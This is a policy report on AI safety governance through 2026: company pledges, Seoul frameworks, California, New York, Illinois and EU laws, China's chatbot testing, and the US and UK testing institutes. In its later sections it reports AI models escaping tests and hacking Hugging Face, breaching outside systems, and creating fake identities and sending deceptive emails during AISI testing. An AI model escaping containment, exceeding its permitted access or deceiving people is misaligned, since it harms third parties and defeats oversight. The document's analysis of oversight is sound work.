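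Vague wording also made the promises easy to keep. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article published a year after the first signing, examined the companies' rewards for reporting faults. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, told Transformer that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

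### The Seoul pledge

The pledge that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check than the White House promises. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats those promises almost item by item as "current best practices" and adds that each company will publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework more easily than they can check how it guards its model weights.

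The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Britain added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI the following February, as MLex (2025) reported.

Twelve of the twenty published a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version and dated the first ones as follows:

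| Company | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | After Seoul |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | After Seoul, but before it appeared on the list of signatories |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Week before Paris |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Week before Paris |
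| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Week before Paris |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Day before Paris |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | First day of Paris |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Second day of Paris |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Week after Paris |

So three companies had a framework before Seoul and nine published one afterwards. It would be wrong to credit the summit with all nine, because the idea was already spreading. In the 245 days between Anthropic's first policy and the opening of the summit, three companies published. At the same pace, the 272 days from then until Nvidia's framework would have produced

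3 × 272 / 245 ≈ 3.3

more. Nine appeared, which suggests that the summit added about six.

This estimate is rough. Google DeepMind may have published when it did because of the approaching summit. If so, the earlier pace was slower, and the summit prompted about eight frameworks, including Google's. But companies might have sped up anyway, since the EU was preparing its own rules. A range of four to eight frameworks seems reasonable.

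The timing is much better evidence of the summit's influence than the total is. Seven companies published within 15 days of each other, around a deadline set nine months earlier, which is hard to explain without the deadline. It is less clear whether the summit caused those companies to write frameworks or only to write them sooner, because the EU's Code of Practice, finished that July, would have required one from any signatory.

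The number of frameworks stopped growing after February 2025. METR counted twelve in both March and December 2025, and Zhu's collection from September 2026 covers the same twelve companies.

### The companies that did not keep the promise

Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept the promise by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

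Sources disagree about whether Zhipu (now Z.ai) has a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists one as published and partly implemented, but METR and Zhu don't count one.

A company could publish a document that lacked what the pledge required. The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signatories just after the Paris summit and found that ten had missed at least one part of the pledge. Six got an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade. The Seoul text required checkable thresholds for intolerable risk, but the Midas Project called the thresholds vague across all the companies. Stelling and colleagues later gave the same twelve frameworks low scores as well. A government can check a deadline more easily than quality, so companies had more reason to publish on time than to publish a good document.

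The signatories also promised to publicly explain any changes in their approach and the reasons for them. Zhu tested something close to this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks with each developer's own account of what had changed. Those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. On a looser test, which counted naming the general type of commitment affected as enough, the figure was 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the percentages are approximate, though the xAI finding doesn't depend on them.

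### China's parallel pledge

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge instead. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort.

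Some of the Chinese pledge's wording is identical to the Seoul text, and both call for red-teaming and openness about what models can do. The Chinese pledge goes further on data security and open-source models. But it lacks Seoul's focus on red lines, so a company could keep it without ever stating what would make a model too dangerous to release.

### What else the summits produced

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 led to more institutions and procedures than any later summit. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* credits it with agreements to create AI safety institutes, test products before release and set up an international panel of experts. Britain and the United States each announced an institute around the time of the summit, and these institutes, unlike a declaration, could test models.

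At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link the institutes in an international network. The network adds no testers, so its value depends on its members' work. Ministers from 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This promise has had little visible effect, because the laws and codes that followed in Europe and the United States let each company set its own thresholds.

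The expert panel's work, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, became the International AI Safety Report. The panel published an interim version in time for Seoul, a full edition before Paris, two updates in late 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in the month of the New Delhi summit. The report is probably the most durable product of the summits. It gives governments without their own experts an alternative to companies' accounts of the evidence, but it is not a safeguard because it requires nothing of anyone.

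Later summits produced less. The Paris summit mattered for safeguards mainly because it was the deadline for the Seoul pledge. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to share statistics about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises could be useful, but neither restricts what a dangerous model can do.

The governments that signed also changed from summit to summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), China signed the Bletchley declaration but not Seoul's. It signed again at Paris, where the United States and Britain declined to.

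### The G7's reporting scheme

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, began a separate effort at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and by December it had a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting scheme to show how companies were following the code. Companies answer 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

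*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first round of reports. The OECD published 19 in May 2025 and had published 24 by late November, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations wrote as AI developers and others as AI users, and several marked multiple questions as not applicable. These differences make the reports hard to compare, although comparison was one of the scheme's main purposes.

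Some companies benefited from filling in the form because their departments had to coordinate and take stock of their risk management. But the scheme has no strong way to verify the answers, and when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, they met objections. So far the scheme has produced documents about safeguards, but there is little sign of new safeguards.

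### Drafts for laws, or a way to delay them

Defenders of these pledges call them prototypes that let governments try out a rule before making it compulsory. The later texts fit that description fairly well. The Seoul pledge asked companies to set thresholds and publish a framework, and California's SB 53 required large developers to do both. The EU's code requires measurable risk tiers, which resemble the checkable thresholds the Seoul pledge asked for. There is an older precedent in China, where Singer reports that recommendations and a voluntary pledge from the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

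However, the American and European drafters could have taken these ideas from METR or from the three frameworks that existed before Seoul. The summit's more distinctive contribution was probably to add Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others to the companies already publishing the kind of document that California later required.

Lawmakers mostly did not slow down after getting the promises, which suggests that pledges are not a major excuse for putting off legislation, as critics worry they are. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month after Bletchley. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after Seoul, though the governor vetoed it. Biden's executive order, which included compulsory reporting, came about three months after the first White House promises.

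The charge is more plausible for the US Congress, which passed no law on frontier developers. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction on AI doesn't need a special explanation. Companies may still have used the pledges in private to argue against particular bills, and the dates don't rule that out.

The pledges seem to have helped later laws slightly more than they hindered them. They worked best while companies expected regulation and faced a deadline. By the time the Paris deadline passed, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and nobody set the remaining signatories a new deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Bengio had warned at Seoul that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Neither host government had the power to make companies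 publish, and eight had still not kept the promise by November 2025.

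## Laws on AI developers in US states, the European Union and China

No law required companies to keep the Seoul pledge. China already had binding rules on chatbots when companies signed it, and legal duties for frontier developers took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. China requires companies to test a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them.

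### How California got its frontier law

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. In California, a bill's sponsors help draft it and lobby for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

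The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed California's SB 1047, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill, a move that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

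Newsom objected that the bill judged models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. In his veto message, quoted in the California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the later bill, he asked for a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He appointed Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to lead an expert group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group finished that June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

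Wiener was already pursuing a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency duties for the largest developers and credited the group's recommendations in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Two sponsors of SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, and the floor analysis lists a third sponsor, the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it in September. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills like California's and New York's risked breaching the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate trade.

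Opponents did not stop SB 53, but industry lobbying weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions. The final version only has a state department send recommendations to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The drafters also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Late amendments restricted the whistleblower protections, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes, and the main ones now cover only employees who assess or manage severe risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

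Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The veto probably shaped the law as much as the expert report did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the turn to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. It was clear without an expert group that companies opposed liability more than any other provision.

### Three state laws on one template

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

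Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). By then, OpenAI had changed its approach to state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the shared template as a route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

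| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What they must publish | A report with each new model. Large developers also publish a safety framework | Much the same | Much the same, plus audit reports |
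| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours, at least in California and Illinois. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The law firm also notes that the federal government could replace Illinois's law less easily than the other two. All three states let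 a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it includes audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### What the state laws added

The laws do not seem to have led any company without a framework to produce one. The same twelve companies had frameworks before California's law, SB 53, took effect and nine months afterwards. This is unsurprising because the two thresholds cover companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had already published theirs. SB 53 did lead to some new paperwork, including the separate compliance document that Anthropic published in December 2025, days before the law took effect.

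The duty to report on each model goes further beyond what developers already did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a model card. xAI released Grok 4 that July without one and added it in August. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any part that outsiders played in it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which few had routinely disclosed.

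SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework, and even weaken it, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Zhu found that developers often failed to identify such changes clearly, a problem this duty addresses.

California's incident-reporting rules have done less well. Nobody outside the state government can count the reports companies have filed, because California will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. In the first well-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The state told Pho that the incident fell below the law's threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to report it.

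That follows from the wording of SB 53, which requires developers to report most types of incident only if they cause an injury, a death or a catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it hurts someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would arguably have had to report the hack under that bill. Wiener told Pho that abandoning the original draft was a mistake.

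OpenAI then called for California's SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress shows one way to strengthen such a law. Its definition of a critical incident does not require that anyone has already suffered harm (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). But the definition leaves out deception by the model, which the state laws include.

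California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far, although investigations are usually private. The closest thing to a test case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. If the attorney general can't or won't settle a dispute about the plain wording of a published document, the legal duty to follow a framework constrains developers much less than it seems to.

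*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, judges SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws and calls it a critical first step. It also says California needs stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. The writers know the law unusually well but are also close to it. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

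### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers have to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk also have to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

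The Act does not specify how much testing or protection is enough, and the Code of Practice provides much of that detail. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and they took comments from about a thousand participants before publishing the Code on 10 July 2025. Bengio chaired the group on technical protections. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so some of the same people worked on the EU Code and on advice to California. Model providers had separate workshops with the drafters, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

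Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

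The Code is stricter than SB 53 about incidents. Signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two, even if nobody has died. They must give the AI Office a safety framework but don't necessarily have to publish it, so the Code's effect is hard to see from outside. Mistral, for example, published no framework after the Seoul summit but may since have given one to the AI Office. The best public sign of an effect is xAI, which had released only a draft in February 2025. It published a full framework on 20 August, less than three weeks after it signed the safety chapter and the EU duties began. xAI was already months behind its own schedule, so it may have published because of the EU duties rather than its summit commitment.

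### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise model providers for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

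The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

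The EU soon faced two sets of accidents: the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic model getting into three outside organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI had by then filed a serious incident report under the EU's AI Act, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to.

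In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

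The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers the accidents. The Commission might answer that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company had set out to test its model on real targets, so the argument is awkward for both sides. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

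The Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall by late November 2026. But it had asked follow-up questions backed by the threat of fines, which is more than any US state had visibly done with its frontier law. Companies that answered had to explain their containment and monitoring to a regulator that could act on their answers.

### China tests chatbots before release

China regulated earlier and chose a different target. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, it submits test results and documents to the CAC's provincial branch, which can run its own tests before the service launches.

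A technical standard from February 2024 sets pass marks for models. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing. The first is fairly loose, since a model that answers one in 20 of the questions it should refuse can still pass.

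The standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights. When a model passes, the authorities therefore learn little about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

Developers changed their behaviour because of these rules. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. Several competitors opened theirs the same day, which is strong evidence that the rules determined the timing, because rival companies would otherwise have had little reason to launch together. Companies also train their models to refuse some requests and add filters on political subjects. DeepSeek's own app, for example, won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services.

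Since 1 September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are in a file's metadata, which platforms are supposed to check. DeepSeek and large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin announced labelling measures as the deadline arrived. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, had years to decide for themselves whether to watermark text, and they made different choices.

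The registration rules apply only to models offered to the public in China. Someone abroad who downloads an open-weight Chinese model doesn't get the filters used in the Chinese service. The rules also give developers no particular reason to write a frontier safety framework. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI operate under one of the strictest release regimes in the world, and METR lists none of them as having published such a framework.

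### Companion chatbots

American states have also passed laws against harms that are already occurring. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, followed in January 2026. Padilla and his supporters pointed to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. SB 243 requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

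SB 243 lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a family can act without waiting for a state official when a chatbot operator fails to follow its suicide-prevention procedure. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, which applies when a developer fails to follow its catastrophic-risk framework. As of June 2026, Congress had enacted none of the five major federal chatbot proposals counted by the Future of Privacy Forum. China published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025 that would require a person to take over when a user mentions suicide.

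### Existing practice or new duties

The view that legislators wrote the leading companies' existing practices into the frontier laws is mostly right about the documents California requires. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The companies it covers already had frameworks, so Anthropic could support the bill and OpenAI could later embrace the template without changing much. A smaller competitor that grows past the thresholds will have to catch up.

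The other view is that the laws turned revocable promises into binding duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, leans toward this view. It compares the three state laws and concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and publication holds developers to their commitments. The view is only partly true of the American laws. A large developer can no longer abandon its framework, hide a material change or skip the report on a new model, but it can still legally remove a promise to pause if it explains why.

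The laws probably do more to stop the least careful large developers from falling further behind than to improve the most careful ones. Anthropic would probably have kept publishing risk reports without SB 53. It is much less certain that xAI would have, since it missed its own deadline for a framework and launched Grok 4 without a model card.

The European and Chinese rules fit neither view well. The EU can order a provider to reduce a risk whatever the provider's own framework says, and China's registration scheme determined when Baidu could launch, so both go beyond enforcing companies' own promises. But a regulator also has to find out whether a developer's claims are true. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European nonprofits, along with politicians and researchers, complain that the EU's most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They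 ask for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Among the states, Illinois has so far gone furthest toward checking developers' claims, but its first audits are more than a year away.

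## Executive orders and government testing institutes

California took 19 months to enact its frontier AI law, and the first of its two bills was vetoed. A president or minister can act within weeks, but has fewer ways to bind a company.

### What a government can do without a new law

An executive can apply an existing law to AI. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, to require reports from AI developers. A president can also tell federal agencies which AI they may buy and how to use it. Ministers can set up a testing institute inside a government department, as Britain did with AISI, and ask companies for access to their models.

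Of these, only the use of existing law compels a private developer to do anything, and only within that law's limits. Just Security argues that President Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme for AI models in June 2026 without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months.

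### What the 2023 order produced

These were the order's main results for safeguards by the time Trump revoked it in January 2025:

| What the order called for | What came of it | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers on models above 10^26 operations, including test results and security | The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and, in September 2024, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finished the rule | Companies that received the survey |
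| Reports from cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 and never finished it | Nobody |
| Rules for the government's own AI | The White House budget office told agencies in March 2024 to test AI that could affect safety or rights, or stop using it by that December | Federal agencies, with some exceptions |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | In April 2024 the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in 2025 | Nobody yet |
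| Guidance on the risks of generative AI | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in July 2024 | Nobody |
| Advice on open-weight models | A Commerce agency recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor them but not restrict them | Nobody |
| Guidance on labelling and detecting AI content | NIST published it in November 2024 | Nobody |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that Biden's order had only two main categories of regulation for companies. The Commerce Department completed neither of the permanent rules. The order did most inside the federal government, where Biden could simply give instructions.

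The order's most useful result for frontier models was arguably the US AI Safety Institute, which it didn't mention by name. The order gave NIST several tasks on testing AI, and within days the Commerce Department announced the institute to carry them out. The institute outlasted the order and is now called CAISI.

### How a testing institute works

A testing institute first needs an agreement with the developer. The US institute signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for public reports on the results. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's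 priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The developer then gives the institute a model, sometimes in a version without the usual protections. Testers use that version to measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past the protections. They look for ways to get past them in the protected version. They report privately to the developer, which decides what to fix and may send a new version for more testing.

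Government testing institutes sometimes publish their results. The American and British institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December.

Three cases from 2025 show the process working:

- CAISI found two security faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.
- AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of the faults and retrained some of its classifiers.
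- The two institutes tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and one of the faults they found led the company to restructure the protection instead of patching it.

Credit is unusually easy to assign here because the companies named the institutes and described the changes they made in response. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and there is no public list of faults that an institute reported and a developer did not fix.

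Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing for hacking ability took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key classifiers. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents, and it is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. An institute that tests unprotected models evidently needs containment as good as a developer's. Several developers' containment also failed that summer.

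### The size of the two institutes

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | About $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No comparable published figure |
| Models tested | More than 30 by December 2025 | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British figures are AISI's own, and the American count of assessments comes from the Commerce Department. The American budget is less certain because it comes from a commercial blog, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, which gives $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in the two years before.

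If the figure is right, AISI has more than eight times as much money as CAISI. At $250,000 per person for salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's higher count is therefore probably a poor measure of the amount of testing, because one assessment can be a quick check of a released model or weeks of work on an unreleased one.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Congress could close CAISI's funding gap by raising the center's 2027 budget, and that the executive branch could move money from elsewhere in NIST or the Commerce Department without waiting for Congress.

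AISI also has better connections within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI repeatedly lost arguments inside the administration in the spring of 2026. It announced its new testing agreements in May but soon had to take the announcement down, a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government*. In June, officials told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Trump's new order, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

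Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The pause in publication deprives buyers and other researchers of an independent view of the models, but it has less effect on fixing faults because the developer can still get the private report.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration began work on a new order after Anthropic revealed in April how good Mythos was at finding software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May that a draft from that month asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign the order the next day but called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026,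 *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the 90-day period would slow product releases.

The version he signed on 2 June allows access for up to 30 days, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls the only substantive difference between the two texts. The change was larger than a cut from 90 days to 30, because the 90 days was a minimum and the 30 is a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model for two days is still within the framework. The draft also counted back from public release, while the signed order counts back from release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners get a model several weeks before the public, the government could see it well over 30 days before general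 release.

The order also moved the main responsibility for testing from Commerce to the National Security Agency, whose benchmarks are classified. If a hacking test were published, attackers could learn what officials worry about, and developers could train their models to score low on it. But developers can't run a secret test in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. The order gives CAISI no role, although the framework's drafters had to consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, among others.

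Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and fix them, and the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

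### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, before the new framework existed, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company limited the launch at the government's request. The limit covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

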